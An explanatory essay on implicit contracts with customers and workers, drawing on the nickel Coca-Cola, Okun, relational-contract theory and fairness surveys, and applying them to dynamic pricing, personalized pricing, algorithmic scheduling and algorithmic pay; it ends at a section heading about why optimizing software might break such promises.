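# Automated pricing and the erosion of implicit contracts with customers and workers

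## What is an implicit contract, and why would a firm keep one?

An implicit contract is a shared, unwritten and usually unspoken understanding about how one side of a trade will treat the other, and no court enforces it. Regular customers of a garage expect the mechanic not to charge them more because their car won't start and they can't shop around. A waiter expects to learn next week's shifts before the week begins. Economists took up the subject in the 1970s, mainly to explain why many prices and wages move so much less than supply and demand would suggest. It also matters now because software sets many prices, work schedules and rates of pay. A program that searches for the most profitable choice will keep an unwritten promise only if doing so is profitable and the program can measure the gain, or if someone builds the promise in as a limit.

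### The five-cent Coca-Cola

In 1886 a 6.5-ounce glass of Coca-Cola cost five cents at an Atlanta soda fountain. The price, by the glass and later by the bottle, stayed there with few exceptions for more than sixty years, and the last nickel Cokes disappeared in 1959. To find out why, Young and Levy went through the company's advertisements, trade notices and internal letters in *Explicit Evidence of an Implicit Contract*.

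Rising costs gave Coca-Cola good reason to charge more. Sugar made up about a third of its costs. The price of sugar had been around five cents a pound for years, then rose to eight cents in May 1917 and sixteen cents in late 1919, when sugar purchases took up about 67% of the company's revenue. During the Second World War the price quadrupled from two cents to eight. Coca-Cola also had market power, with roughly half of the American market for bottled soft drinks by the 1940s.

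No customer could have sued over a six-cent Coke, and Coca-Cola did not even have legal control over what shops charged. But the company repeated its pledge of a nickel price everywhere. In 1913 alone it handed out five million small metal signs and two million serving trays, much of it printed with "5¢". A metal sign lasts for years and would embarrass the company once the price changed, so every sign made the promise a little harder to break. In 1916, as costs rose, the company notified druggists that it would absorb the increase itself. Robert Woodruff, who ran Coca-Cola for decades, wrote to a Georgia newspaperman in 1948 that holding the nickel price had been difficult, and that the goodwill it earned was one of the compensations.

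The letters also show that managers feared how customers would react to a higher price. A chain of filling stations converted about 600 machines to take dimes, then went back to nickels after a public outcry. In Alexandria, Louisiana, customers bought all the Coke they could find at the old price, then boycotted it at the new one. Coca-Cola was worried enough to hire consultants to study prices and customer reactions in 27 towns.

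The company's implicit promise covered the drink's taste as well as its price. Young and Levy count seven changes to the formula in 73 years, most of them forced on the company or intended to keep the taste constant, and they regard only one as a true change in quality. When wartime shortages pushed Woodruff into allowing a little saccharin in 1942, he wrote that he would rather do nothing of the kind "except as a matter of life and death". In *Promise, Trust and Betrayal*, Levy and Young (2019) describe a 1930 decision in which the company accepted a permanently higher cost on every unit rather than a one-time expense. They treat the choice as evidence of how much a breach would have cost.

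Levy and Young first offered two other explanations for the nickel price in *The Real Thing*. One was that vending machines accepted only a single coin, so the smallest convenient price rise was from a nickel to a dime, or 100%. The other was a written contract. In 1899 Coca-Cola had sold its bottling rights along with a right to buy syrup at a fixed price forever. The company could then earn more only by selling more syrup, so it wanted the price in the shops to stay low. That contract lasted until 1921, so it cannot by itself explain the 38 years that followed. To explain those years, Young and Levy add the promise to customers. But the replacement contract also set the syrup price by formula ($1.17 a gallon, with a surcharge when sugar rose above seven cents a pound), so Coca-Cola probably still had some of its old motive for keeping the shop price low, and the promise served its own interests.

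In the economics of implicit contracts, keeping a promise more or less has to benefit the firm. The nickel Coke lasted because keeping the price was worth more to the company than breaking it, and it ended when postwar inflation changed that. By 1950, 125 of the 1,100 bottlers had raised their prices to shops. By 1951 about a third had, and the company took "5¢" out of its advertising. The company had also considered something like an open renegotiation, in which bottlers would advertise a new standard price as energetically as they had the old one, but Young and Levy found no sign that anyone carried out the plan.

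### Okun's invisible handshake

The idea that such understandings run through the whole economy comes largely from Arthur Okun, an American economist at the Brookings Institution. He was puzzled that in the recession of 1970–71, employers with no union gave general pay rises even though they had no vacancies, a stack of applications and hardly anyone quitting. In *The Invisible Handshake and the Inflationary Process*, Okun (1980) recalled asking business owners why they would pay more for labour they could already get in excess. One of them had raised pay by 7% despite losing sales and profits and cutting his workforce. He explained that he did not "take advantage" of his workers while he had the "upper hand", and that he could count on them to remember it when jobs became plentiful again.

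Okun called this arrangement the invisible handshake, after Adam Smith's invisible hand. Firms honour certain general commitments that no contract requires because they expect to profit from doing so over many years, good and bad. Okun stressed that this was self-interest, since the employer is minimizing payroll costs over a longer period than the current quarter.

Okun then divided markets into two sorts. In an auction market, an impersonal mechanism moves the price until supply equals demand. Soybeans, cotton, hides and company shares trade this way, because one unit is as good as another and there are many buyers and sellers. In what he called a customer market, sellers set the price and buyers return to sellers they trust. Haircuts, restaurant meals and machine tools are sold this way. The labour counterpart is the career job, in which worker and employer expect to stay together for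 years. Prices in the two sorts of market behave differently in a slump. Between May 1974 and March 1975, in a deep recession, the prices of industrial raw materials fell by 15% on average. Over the same ten months, producers' prices for finished consumer goods, excluding food and fuel, rose by 10%, although both groups of sellers faced weak demand and had much the same information about it.

An earlier paper, *Inflation* (Okun 1975), gives the fullest explanation of why a seller in a customer market would leave its price alone when demand rises. Imagine a city with many similar small hotels, each able to change its rate every night to fill its rooms. A guest who was satisfied last time and believes the hotel will offer the same deal again doesn't need to shop around to know the terms. Finding out what the other hotels offer takes time and trouble. Okun pictured that information as written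 on a card that sells for a noticeable price. A satisfied guest has little reason to buy the card, but a guest who finds that the rate has gone up does, and may then never come back. So an innkeeper who wants guests to come back in effect pledges to keep the offer steady, and in return the guests don't shop around.

Both sides gain from this. The guest avoids searching and the hotel avoids the expense of winning a new guest, so they share a surplus that neither would have with a stranger. Okun insisted that such relationships make the economy more efficient and should not be mistaken for monopoly power. But they do give the seller some short-run power over price, and a temptation to use it. Most regulars would pay somewhat more today without checking elsewhere, but over months word gets around and they drift away. Demand is therefore inelastic in the short run and much more elastic in the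 long run, and the long-run elasticity is hard and expensive to measure. A seller who looks only at this week's sales will conclude that a price rise loses almost no business.

No seller can promise the same price forever, so an implicit contract needs a rule for changing it. According to Okun, the usual rule is that price follows cost. A supplier may justify an increase by citing higher costs, but not by saying that demand is strong and it wants a larger share of the surplus, even when that is true. In Okun's steel example, loyal buyers kept paying the domestic price when steel was plentiful, even though identical imported steel could sell for 10% or more below it. In return, when steel was scarce, the domestic mills assured those buyers of supplies, in amounts matched to their past purchases, at prices below those of imports.

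Career jobs work in much the same way, except that the firm setting the price is now the buyer. It spends money to recruit and train workers and recovers the money later by paying experienced workers a bit less than they add to revenue but more than they could earn elsewhere, so it needs them to stay. Okun suggested that quits stay low as long as pay is at or above the level that workers consider fair and jump once it falls below, so a pay cut puts the firm's whole investment in training at risk. Firms in a slump therefore prefer layoffs to wage cuts, since laid-off workers cannot accuse the firm of using its advantage to get the same work for less.

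Implicit contracts cover different things in different countries. In Okun's day, large Japanese firms were expected to provide steady jobs through good times and bad, while American firms kept wages steady and laid workers off. Okun acknowledged that he could not fully explain the difference. He also described the 1975 theory as a skeleton with no empirical flesh on it. That caution is fair, because the ideas grew out of conversations with executives and broad movements in price indexes.

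### Wage insurance

Other economists used the phrase differently from Okun. Rosen (1985), in the survey *Implicit Contracts*, traces the idea to three papers from 1974 and 1975 by Martin Baily, Donald Gordon and Costas Azariadis, and says that Azariadis apparently coined the term. All three treated an implicit contract as a form of insurance.

A worker's main asset is the ability to work, which can't be spread over twenty employers the way an investor spreads money over twenty shares. A firm's owners can diversify, so they can bear risk more easily. Suppose an hour of someone's labour is worth $30 to the firm in good times and $20 in bad times, with equal odds. The firm could pay exactly that and let the worker's income swing, or it could pay a steady $25. With the steady wage, the worker in effect pays a $5 insurance premium in good times and receives a $5 payout in bad times. Azariadis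 and Stiglitz (1983), in *Implicit Contracts and Fixed Price Equilibria*, describe the firm as if it had a production department that credits workers with what their labour is worth, an insurance department that adds or subtracts, and an accounting department that pays the result. Under this theory, wages can be sticky even when people are rational and the market is working. Rosen stresses that a wage that looks rigid may be one instalment in a perfectly flexible long-term deal.

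The deal is hard to enforce. In good times, a worker who is worth $30 to the firm receives $25, so she has a reason to leave if another employer offers $28. If she does, she has had the protection against bad times without accepting lower pay in good times, and the firm has no written contract to take to court. Azariadis and Stiglitz wrote that such contracts have to enforce themselves or rest on reputation. One remedy in the literature of the time was to pay people less at first and more later, so that a worker who quits early gives up money. But this gives the employer a reason to break the deal by pushing out workers just as their better-paid years begin. The model behind the remedy assumed that firms were reliable, which is what this section needs to explain.

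Rosen's survey acknowledges that the theory treats an implicit contract "as if" it were an explicit one, with every term worked out in advance. That is a reasonable way to study how risk gets shared, but it does little to explain when a firm will break its word. Explaining that requires the other tradition, which starts from the possibility of a breach.

### Promises that enforce themselves

In the second tradition, an implicit contract holds only as long as each side values the continuing relationship more than what it could gain by breaking the contract. Economists now mostly call such agreements relational contracts. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, preferred "relational" because "implicit" makes the terms sound vague, when the parties often need to understand them very clearly. Relational contracts also fill the holes in written ones.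 Baker and colleagues mention a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers that still had important gaps, which the two sides covered by informal agreement.

Firms usually rely on such arrangements because what was promised can't be proved in court. An employer and a worker can both see whether the work is good, but neither can demonstrate it to a judge, so a court couldn't enforce a contract that required "good work". Clive Bull (1987) analysed how a firm in this situation could be trusted to pay discretionary bonuses, and MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, worked out the full set of agreements that can hold without court enforcement.

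An implicit contract can hold when both sides expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose a firm promises a worker a bonus for doing a job well, which takes effort. If the two will never meet again, the firm keeps the money. The worker foresees this and makes no effort, so both end up worse off than if the firm's promise had been credible. If the relationship continues, a firm that cheats saves one bonus but loses the worker's good work in every later period. When that future work is worth enough to the firm, it pays the bonus.

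For a firm facing a customer, this reduces to one line. The firm keeps its promise when

G ≤ q × v × d/(1 − d)

Here G is the one-time gain from breaking the promise, q is the chance that the customer leaves because of it, v is the margin the firm earns from that customer in each period, and d is the weight the firm puts on the next period compared with this one. A dollar of margin next period is worth d today, a dollar the period after is worth d × d, and so on. The last term, d/(1 − d), is the sum of these values over all future periods.

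Suppose a regular customer brings in $5 of margin a week, and a broken promise has a one in ten chance of losing that customer. If d is 0.99, then d/(1 − d) is 99, and the expected loss from breaking the promise is 0.1 × $5 × 99, or $49.50. If the customer is in a bind today and the firm could make an extra $20 by taking advantage of that, it should refuse. Even a firm that cares only about profit would need to gain more than $49.50 to break the promise.

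A weekly weight of 0.99 compounds to only about 0.59 over a year, far below what interest rates alone would give, because d also has to cover the chance that the relationship ends for an unrelated reason, such as the customer moving away or the shop closing. Baker and colleagues note that their own model can be read the same way, with parties who live forever or, equivalently, stop at a random date.

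The answer is sensitive to each number. If d falls to 0.95, the expected loss drops to $9.50, so the $20 is worth taking. If d stays the same but the chance of departure, q, falls from 10% to 4%, the loss is $19.80, just less than the $20 gain. A customer who never notices the breach won't leave because of it, so q is small wherever breaches are hard to see. And v is only what the firm earns from a customer beyond what it would earn from a replacement. A café on a street full of tourists loses almost nothing when one of them never returns, so its food tends to be worse.

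The one-line condition simplifies what MacLeod and Malcomson proved. In their model, both sides have something to lose and can pay each other money. Proper work can continue indefinitely if c is no greater than s × d/(1 − d), where c is what it costs the supplier to do the job properly this period and s is the joint gain per period from staying together, compared with what the two could get apart. It makes no difference which side would lose more from a split, because that side can promise the other a bonus and will have reason to pay it. In a retrospective under the same title, MacLeod and Malcomson (2023) call the cost c the reneging temptation and note that relational contracts can deliver very little where d is low, for example because of high interest rates or weak legal institutions. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, similarly found that self-enforcement limits how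 much compensation an employer can promise. A shop with ten thousand customers cannot negotiate a side payment with each one, so the one-line condition, which counts only the firm's own loss, seems the better guide for consumer prices.

Theorists worried for years that a customer's threat to leave after a breach would be empty. Both sides can still gain from trading, so a sensible customer should forgive the breach, and a firm that expects forgiveness has no reason to behave. In the solution that MacLeod and Malcomson credit to work by Eric van Damme and later Levin, the relationship continues on terms that give all the future gain to the injured party. The cheater is still punished, and because no surplus is lost, the two sides have nothing to gain jointly by renegotiating. An airline does something roughly similar when it keeps a furious passenger by offering an upgrade. The objection has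 less force for consumers anyway, because a customer who goes to the shop across the road after a nasty surprise gives up little by leaving.

A second difficulty, which is harder to get rid of, is that the condition identifies which promises can survive but not which one will. If s and d are large enough, many understandings are possible between the same two parties, including bad ones and none at all, and which of them prevails depends on what each side believes about the other. MacLeod and Malcomson considered this perhaps the most important message of their 1989 paper. An implicit contract with customers or workers is therefore partly a set of shared, habitual expectations, and a firm can lose one by making people unsure whether it exists.

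Implicit contracts also have a last-period problem. A worker about to retire or a customer about to move away can no longer punish the firm, so it might as well cheat them. If everyone expects this, the promise could unravel from the last period backward. Bull's answer was that others are watching, so a firm that cheats its retirees will have to deal with younger workers who have heard about it. The same holds for a shop whose customers talk to one another, where the margin at stake is much larger than one person's $5 a week.

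There are two kinds of broken promise under this condition. In a profitable breach, G is larger than the loss, so the firm gains from breaking its word even after counting everything that happens later. In a mistaken breach, G is smaller than the loss, but the firm breaks its word anyway because the person or software making the decision did not count the customers who would leave. Better measurement can prevent mistaken breaches, but it does not prevent profitable ones and may well encourage them.

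### What firms say about their own promises

This theory could be right and still matter little in practice. One way to check is to ask the people who set prices, as the Princeton economist Alan Blinder did. Between April 1990 and March 1992, he and his graduate students interviewed 200 American firms, chosen at random with larger firms more likely to be picked. Of the firms they approached, 61% agreed to take part. *On Sticky Prices* (Blinder 1994) reports that the median firm changed the prices of its main products 1.3 times a year. Firms accounting for 78% of output repriced once a quarter or less. Only 1.6% repriced more than once a day, which suggests how small the auction part of the economy was then.

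The interviewers described in plain English twelve theories of why prices are slow to change, and asked how important each was in the respondent's company, on a scale from 1 (totally unimportant) to 4 (very important). Okun's theory, that firms tacitly agree with customers to keep prices stable, came fourth with an average of 2.40, and 50.5% of firms called it at least moderately important. Three theories scored higher: firms wait for their competitors to move first (2.77), prices follow costs with a delay (2.66), and firms adjust delivery times or service before they change the price (2.58). Written contracts came fifth at 2.11. The cost of physically changing prices, an explanation popular with theorists in the 1980s, averaged 1.89.

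The average score of 2.40 understates how seriously firms with implicit contracts take them. Blinder first asked whether a firm had any implicit contracts with its customers, and 68.3% said yes. The others automatically received a score of 1. Without them, the average is about 3.05, slightly above the 3.0 that Blinder suggested as a realistic mark for an excellent theory. Other theories in the list also had preliminary questions and their scores would rise too, so the ranking might not change. Blinder seems to have expected little of the theory. Earlier in the same paper, he writes that long-term implicit contracts, however important for labour, must be "vastly less important in the product market".

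Fabiani, Druant and colleagues (2005) found similar evidence in a much larger European study, *The Pricing Behaviour of Firms in the Euro Area*, which combined surveys by nine national central banks covering more than 11,000 firms. They concluded that customer relationships, in the form of explicit and implicit contracts, are a main cause of sticky prices, along with firms' reluctance to change prices before their rivals do. Rising costs moved prices more than falling costs did, but a rise in demand was *less* likely to change a price than a fall in demand. This fits Okun's account particularly well, because the firms were readier to pass on higher costs than to take advantage of higher demand. The evidence is only suggestive, though, since Blinder's American firms had shown little asymmetry of any kind.

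Evidence on wages is thinner. Okun's conversations with small-business owners are vivid but anecdotal. In 1990, Blinder and a student, Don Choi, asked a small group of personnel managers about the implicit-contract theory of wages. About half found it plausible or relevant, according to *Why Study Price Stickiness*, the opening chapter of the book on Blinder's survey of prices.

These answers call for some caution, because "we don't take advantage of our customers" is a flattering explanation for a manager to give, and an interviewer who reads the theory aloud makes it easy to agree with. But the same managers rejected several theories that would have flattered them just as much. Only 10%, for example, gave any real weight to the idea that they avoid price cuts for fear that customers would suspect lower quality. The safest reading is that in the 1990s and early 2000s, a large share of the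 people who set prices believed they had an unwritten obligation to their customers and said that it slowed them down. Surveys of firms cannot show whether customers saw the obligation in the same way or would have punished a breach.

### Pricing, scheduling and pay by software

The managers in these surveys made their decisions a few times a year, and most could have explained them to a customer in person. In four practices, software now makes such decisions, wholly or in part.

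Under dynamic pricing, prices change with demand or supply but are the same for everyone at a given moment. Personalized pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, sets a price for one person using data about that person. Algorithmic scheduling uses software to forecast demand and to assign, add or cancel shifts to match it. Algorithmic pay replaces a fixed rate with pay offers computed for each job, and sometimes for each worker.

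Okun discussed the principle behind most of these practices before firms could carry them out cheaply. A hotel that uses dynamic pricing is the do-it-yourself auctioneer of his 1975 paper, and he thought a sensible innkeeper would decline to become one. He said more bluntly that a firm would destroy its long-term relationships with employees or customers if it paid similar employees different wages or charged its customers different prices. Among European firms surveyed thirty years later, however, Fabiani and colleagues found that price discrimination was common, even though the same data showed that customer relationships kept prices steady.

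## What do customers and workers believe they are owed?

Most of the managers in Blinder's survey said they had an unwritten understanding with their customers. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) offers evidence on whether customers and workers see one too, and what they think its terms are. It reports telephone surveys of randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver, conducted between May 1984 and July 1985. Interviewers called in the evening, read people a short story about a firm, and asked whether its action was completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. Roughly 100 to 200 people answered each question. When two stories differed in one detail, different people heard each version, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other.

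In the best-known scenario, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the respondents, 82% called this unfair. In another, a transport mix-up causes a local shortage of lettuce, and a grocer who has to pay 30 cents a head more than usual raises his own price by 30 cents. 
Here, 79% found the increase acceptable. Both scenarios involve a shortage and a higher price, but the hardware store makes an extra $5 on each shovel, while the grocer makes no more than before.

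### Reference transactions and dual entitlement

Kahneman and colleagues explain these answers with a rule that people seem to apply in steps. People first look for a precedent, called the reference transaction, which is the past or usual price, wage or rent against which they judge a new one. If the two sides have dealt with each other before, the precedent is normally the most recent one, unless the firm made clear that it was temporary. For a new customer or worker, it is the going rate. The precedent also includes the firm's usual profit.

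People then work out who has gained and who has lost compared with the precedent. When the store raised the price of shovels by $5 after the snowstorm, it gained $5 and the customer lost $5. If the wholesale price had also risen by $5, the customer would still have lost $5, but the store would have gained nothing.

The verdict follows from a norm that Kahneman and colleagues call dual entitlement. Under this norm, customers and workers are entitled to the reference terms, and the firm is entitled to its reference profit. The firm may not increase its profit by denying customers or workers the terms they are used to, but it may pass on the whole loss when its profit is threatened.

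Most respondents accepted that a firm may protect its existing profit, even at the expense of customers or workers. A rent increase to cover a landlord's higher costs was acceptable to 75%, even though the tenant was on a fixed income and would have to move out. When a profitable company cut wages by 5% because unemployed people would work for less, 77% called it unfair, but only 32% did when the company was losing money. Respondents objected to a price increase when the higher cost did not apply to the goods being sold, and 79% thought it unfair for a grocer to raise the price of peanut butter already on the shelves after hearing that the next delivery would cost more.

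The norm is more lenient than Okun's rule that price follows cost when costs fall. Only 47% of respondents objected when a hypothetical factory kept the price of a table the same after the cost of making it dropped by $20. Respondents were also more forgiving when a firm withdrew something extra than when it imposed a loss. If a car dealer facing a shortage charged $200 above the list price, 71% called it unfair, but 42% did if he cancelled a $200 discount. Similarly, 62% objected to a 7% pay cut in a town with no inflation, and 22% to a 5% raise when inflation was 12%, although the workers' buying power fell by about the same amount.

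### What the answers imply for pricing software

These surveys are older than the software, but several of the stories describe what it does.

| What the firm does | Main answer | Automated practice it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the price of snow shovels after a storm | 82% unfair | Dynamic pricing that follows demand |
| Adds a 30-cent cost increase to the price of lettuce | 79% acceptable | Dynamic pricing that follows only cost |
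| Cuts a current worker from $9 an hour to $7 because others now work for $7 | 83% unfair | Algorithmic pay that lowers rates when more workers are available |
| Pays that worker's replacement $7 | 73% acceptable | Algorithmic pay for people with no earlier rate |
| Charges 5% more in the one town where a grocery chain has no rival | 76% unfair | Software that sets each store's prices by local competition |
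| Raises a tenant's rent by an extra $40 a month because she is unlikely to move | 91% unfair | Personalized pricing |
| Hires whichever qualified candidate asks for the lowest salary | 64% unfair | Algorithmic pay that searches for the lowest offer a worker will take |

Respondents came closest to unanimity in condemning a landlord who raises a tenant's rent because he has learned that her new job is very close to the house. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people find it exceptionally offensive when a firm deliberately exploits one person's dependence. A personalized pricing system does the same thing whenever it charges someone more because data show that they are unlikely to leave. Such a system can also offer discounts, but none of the stories involved a discount for one person.

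Customers may find a small price increase about as unfair as a larger one. In the story of the chain with no rival, some respondents heard that prices were 10% or 15% higher instead of 5%, and their answers hardly changed. People objected to the reason for the increase and paid little attention to its size.

Respondents also objected to auctions, even for luxuries. In one scenario, a store finds one last Cabbage Patch doll a week before Christmas, when the toy has sold out everywhere, and auctions it to customers. Of those asked, 74% called this unfair, but only 21% did when the money would go to UNICEF. So people seem to dislike the firm's gain more than the bidding itself. They don't object to selling shares, paintings or houses at whatever price the market will bear. Kahneman and colleagues suggest this is because buyers can resell these things, so they don't see a high price as a loss.

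The rule is harder to apply where prices or wages change constantly. A delivery platform can present every job as a new transaction with its own rate, and respondents accepted new terms for new work. When a house painter switched to landscaping, where wages were lower, 63% accepted that he cut his assistants' pay from $9 to $7. But the delivery worker is doing the same work for the same firm, so yesterday's rate might still serve as the reference. Hotels that charge by season have a similar problem. Kahneman and colleagues expected guests to take the cheap off-season rate as the reference and see the peak rate as a rip-off. By that logic, every low price that a dynamic system offers could make its high prices seem less fair.

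None of the published questions concerned working hours. For algorithmic scheduling, the surveys offer only an analogy.

### Predictions about prices and wages

Kahneman and colleagues predicted that if firms respect these norms, markets should depart from a simple model of supply and demand in four ways. When demand jumps but costs do not, prices stay the same for a while and goods run out. When a seller offers several things that cost about the same to provide, such as seats for different matches, the most popular ones sell out because the seller charges too little for them. Prices respond more to costs than to demand, and more to rising costs than to falling ones. Firms prefer to cut prices through temporary discounts, since people resent the end of a discount less than an increase in the normal price.

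For the first prediction, they point to a petrol shortage on the American West Coast in 1920. Standard Oil of California, the dominant supplier, rationed petrol and held its price, although no price controls were in force or threatened. Its internal documents show that its officers wanted to seem fair. Prices were higher in the East, where there was no shortage but suppliers paid more for crude oil. The later survey of euro-area firms also fits the third prediction, at least partly, because those firms reacted more to rising costs than to rising demand.

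The predictions for wages are similar. Pay should depend more on how the firm is doing than on local unemployment, and firms should pay their most sought-after staff less than rivals would offer. Unlike the wage-insurance theory, this account can explain steady pay in jobs that nobody expects to keep for long. Okun had noticed, for example, that car washers and stock clerks seldom took pay cuts in recessions.

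A firm might comply because it fears losing business. In one sample, 68% of respondents said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. In a separate sample, 69% said they would switch if the nearer store discriminated against its older workers.

### Later surveys

The contrast between cost and demand has held up in several countries. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat, 2019) collects the evidence, including surveys of 1,750 households in Switzerland and Germany and 307 people in the Netherlands, and a 1991 survey comparing Russians with Americans. The paper also describes a study by Sarah Maxwell that addressed the possibility that people object to the snow shovel price increase only because it profits from an emergency. She asked 72 students in Florida about price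 increases after a surge in demand. The increase seemed unfair to 86% of them when hardship had caused the surge, and still did to 69% when the surge was ordinary.

Later studies give less support to the idea that firms may keep their cost savings. In one that Eyster and colleagues cite, 189 business students considered a department store whose cost for a rug rose by $20 and then fell back. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the store's fairness at +2.3 if it lowered its price again and at −0.4 if it did not. So people may expect a firm to reverse a price increase once the reason for it is gone, even if they don't expect it to share every saving.

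There appears to be no preregistered replication of the 1986 questions. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman repeated 17 related problems from Thaler's work on how people think about money and found support for 12. The study closest to a direct test is *Price Gouging or Market Forces?* (2024), in which Snir, Levy and colleagues used the same four-point scale with 904 Americans and 1,043 Israelis in November and December 2020. Each respondent heard that prices of goods such as facemasks, chicken and Dijon mustard had risen by about 30%. The stated reason was higher demand or a supply shortage caused by lockdowns, or no reason was given.

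| Reason given for the increase | Unacceptable, US | Unacceptable, Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Supply shortage | 46% | 68% |
| Higher demand | 56% | 82% |
| None | 57% | 82% |

The effect is in the same direction as in the 1986 results but far smaller. Responses to the shovel and lettuce stories differed by more than 60 percentage points, while the gap in the newer study was about 11 points in the United States and 15 in Israel. The comparison isn't quite fair to the newer study, because a supply shortage can push up a price without raising the seller's costs, whereas the grocer's cost rose by exactly the amount he added. Still, Snir and colleagues show that people don't always accept a price increase when they know the reason for it. About two-thirds of Americans objected to a higher price for toilet paper even when they knew that supply was short.

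People judged an unexplained price increase just as harshly as one caused by demand. Automated price increases rarely come with a reason, so customers may see those based on costs as profiteering. Eyster and colleagues add that customers generally infer too little about a firm's costs from its prices. They cite a survey in which 362 people in New Jersey imagined that all prices and incomes had risen by 25%. A $400 armchair now cost $500, the same in real terms, yet 38% said they would be less likely to buy it.

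Dual entitlement also barely addresses quality, which Coca-Cola's promise covered along with price. Friedman and Toubia (2022), in *Pricing Fairness in a Pandemic*, ran ten online studies between May and September 2020. In one, respondents judged a yoga studio's decision to keep its price after an outside shock. They rated it 5.95 on a nine-point fairness scale if the classes had become worth $5 less to customers, and 6.57 if the classes had become $5 cheaper to provide. So a firm's entitlement to its usual profit is a little weaker when customers get less for their money, although both averages are above the midpoint.

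The kind of cost matters too. A hotel that raised rates by 5% to pay for extra cleaning scored 7.20, while one that did so to leave rooms empty for social distancing scored 6.15. Friedman and Toubia found no such difference for airlines. If the hotel result is general, it is a problem for revenue-management software, which counts an unsold or underpriced room as a cost, because guests seem less willing to count it as one.

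People object to price surges partly because they don't think about supply. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022), in *Is the Price Right?*, surveyed 7,612 people in Canada and the United States and found widespread disapproval of surges. Disapproval fell when respondents considered that higher prices could increase supply and so give more people access to the goods, but some remained even when the efficiency gain was explicit.

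### Do people act on these opinions?

There are good reasons to think that people who call a price unfair in a telephone survey mean it, even though their answers have no consequences for them. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, asked 1,602 American adults to divide earnings between pairs of people. Some respondents knew that one of the people was real and that a respondent's choice would set that person's pay for a month, up to $5,700. They answered almost the same way as those who knew that every case was hypothetical. Elias and colleagues likewise found that respondents' views on price surges were consistent with their choices in a donation task with real money.

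But people may sincerely disapprove of something without giving up anything to act on that view, and Hufe and Weishaar's respondents were dividing other people's money. *Estimating the distaste for price gouging with incentivized consumer reports* (Holz, Jimenez Duran and Laguna-Müggenburg, 2024) provides stronger evidence. More than 75% of its subjects paid to report sellers who had raised the price of protective equipment, even if other people were willing to buy at that price. They did so partly because they disliked the firm's profits or markups. In a laboratory experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, about three-quarters of students gave up a dollar each by choosing to split $10 evenly with a stranger who had treated someone else fairly, rather than $12 with a stranger who had not.

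Reporting a seller or giving up a dollar in a laboratory doesn't show that a customer would change shops. Urbany, Madden and Dickson surveyed 40 American consumers in 1989 about a new 25-cent fee at cash machines. Of those who thought the fee unfair, 52% said they would switch banks, against 35% of the others. Eyster and colleagues cite this as evidence that unfairness drives customers away. Friedman and Toubia, however, cite the same study as evidence that judgments of fairness often don't match what people say they will do. A survey of 40 people can't settle much. And because 35% of those who didn't think the fee unfair also said they would switch, the 68% in the drugstore question probably overstates the effect of unfairness alone.

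### How norms adapt

According to Kahneman and colleagues, people judge fairness against the reference transaction because "it is normal, not necessarily because it is just". People get used to any stable state of affairs, so terms they first saw as unfair can become the new reference. For example, charging more than the list price for a popular car might spread slowly among dealers until buyers no longer see it as unfair.

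*What Makes a Price Fair?* (Herz and Taubinsky, 2018) reports three laboratory experiments with 444 subjects that produced this effect. In the main experiment, students in Zurich spent 15 rounds in one of two markets in which proposers offered responders a share of 100 chips. Offers averaged 78 chips in the market where two proposers competed for one responder, and 31 in the market where two responders competed for one proposer. Everyone then played 15 rounds of the same game without competition. The responder named the smallest offer they would accept, and if the actual offer was lower, both players got nothing.

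Responders used to generous offers initially demanded 49 chips on average, while those used to poor offers demanded 36. The gap shrank by about half over the 15 rounds. There were only 75 responders, and the difference across all rounds is statistically weak, but it is in the direction Kahneman and colleagues had predicted.

In the other two experiments, some subjects switched roles between the two parts, and some learned the average offers in both markets. This let Herz and Taubinsky separate the effect of what people had been paid from the effect of what they had only seen. Between half and three-quarters of the total effect came from what they had seen. If the same holds in shops, a customer's idea of a fair price depends a good deal on what other people pay. A firm with personalized prices would then have a reason to control which of those prices its customers see.

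Adaptation also gives firms a reason to charge high prices because, as Herz and Taubinsky point out, a high price today makes customers more willing to pay a high price later. A firm that can withstand customers' initial anger over a broken promise may therefore lose far fewer of them to the same practice afterwards. However, the experiments only changed how much people would accept. They did not test whether people stop caring *why* a price went up, and the landlord who exploits a tenant's new job may look just as bad after twenty years of personalized rents.

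### A promise or a habit?

A firm that ignores these norms may not have broken a promise. Coca-Cola printed "5¢" on millions of signs, but the hardware store never promised anything about shovels, and someone who has never shopped there can object to the new price as strongly as a regular customer. When Kahneman and colleagues asked some people what fairness required and others what the firm would do, the answers were similar, as we would expect if people come to feel entitled to whatever usually happens.

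Respondents also did not seem to think that firms behave well out of fear of losing customers. On average, they expected 3.6 out of ten mechanics to save a regular customer money by repairing a part instead of replacing it, and 3.7 out of ten to do the same for a tourist. Under the self-enforcement condition, regular customers should fare much better than tourists. These norms therefore also apply outside relational contracts, where the customer has no future business to withhold.

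But habit alone can't explain the answers either. People accepted the lettuce price and condemned the shovel price, though both were equally unexpected, so they were judging the firm's excuse as well as their own surprise. The entitlement also belongs to particular people. A worker on $9 an hour has a claim to that wage, but her replacement doesn't, even though the job is the same. Promises are similar in both respects, because some excuses for breaking them count and a particular person can complain if they are broken.

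The norm seems to work like the legal default terms that fill gaps in a written contract. A firm takes on these terms by opening for business, and it can change them more easily for new customers and workers than for existing ones. A firm that phases in demand-based prices may therefore let down people who relied on the old prices, even if its customers eventually see nothing wrong with the new ones.

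If that is right, a firm could avoid some of the trouble by stating its terms in advance. Evidence comes from experiments based on the theory that a contract sets what each side feels entitled to. A contract that leaves the price open is more flexible, but it can leave one side feeling short-changed, and that side may respond by doing only the minimum. *Contracts as reference points*, a replication, confirmed that sellers cut corners more often under flexible contracts than under rigid ones, but did not find support for the related idea that people regard terms as fairer when competition has produced them. Defending a fluctuating price as what the market will bear may therefore do little to make it seem fair.

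## Why might an optimizing system break a promise that a manager would keep?

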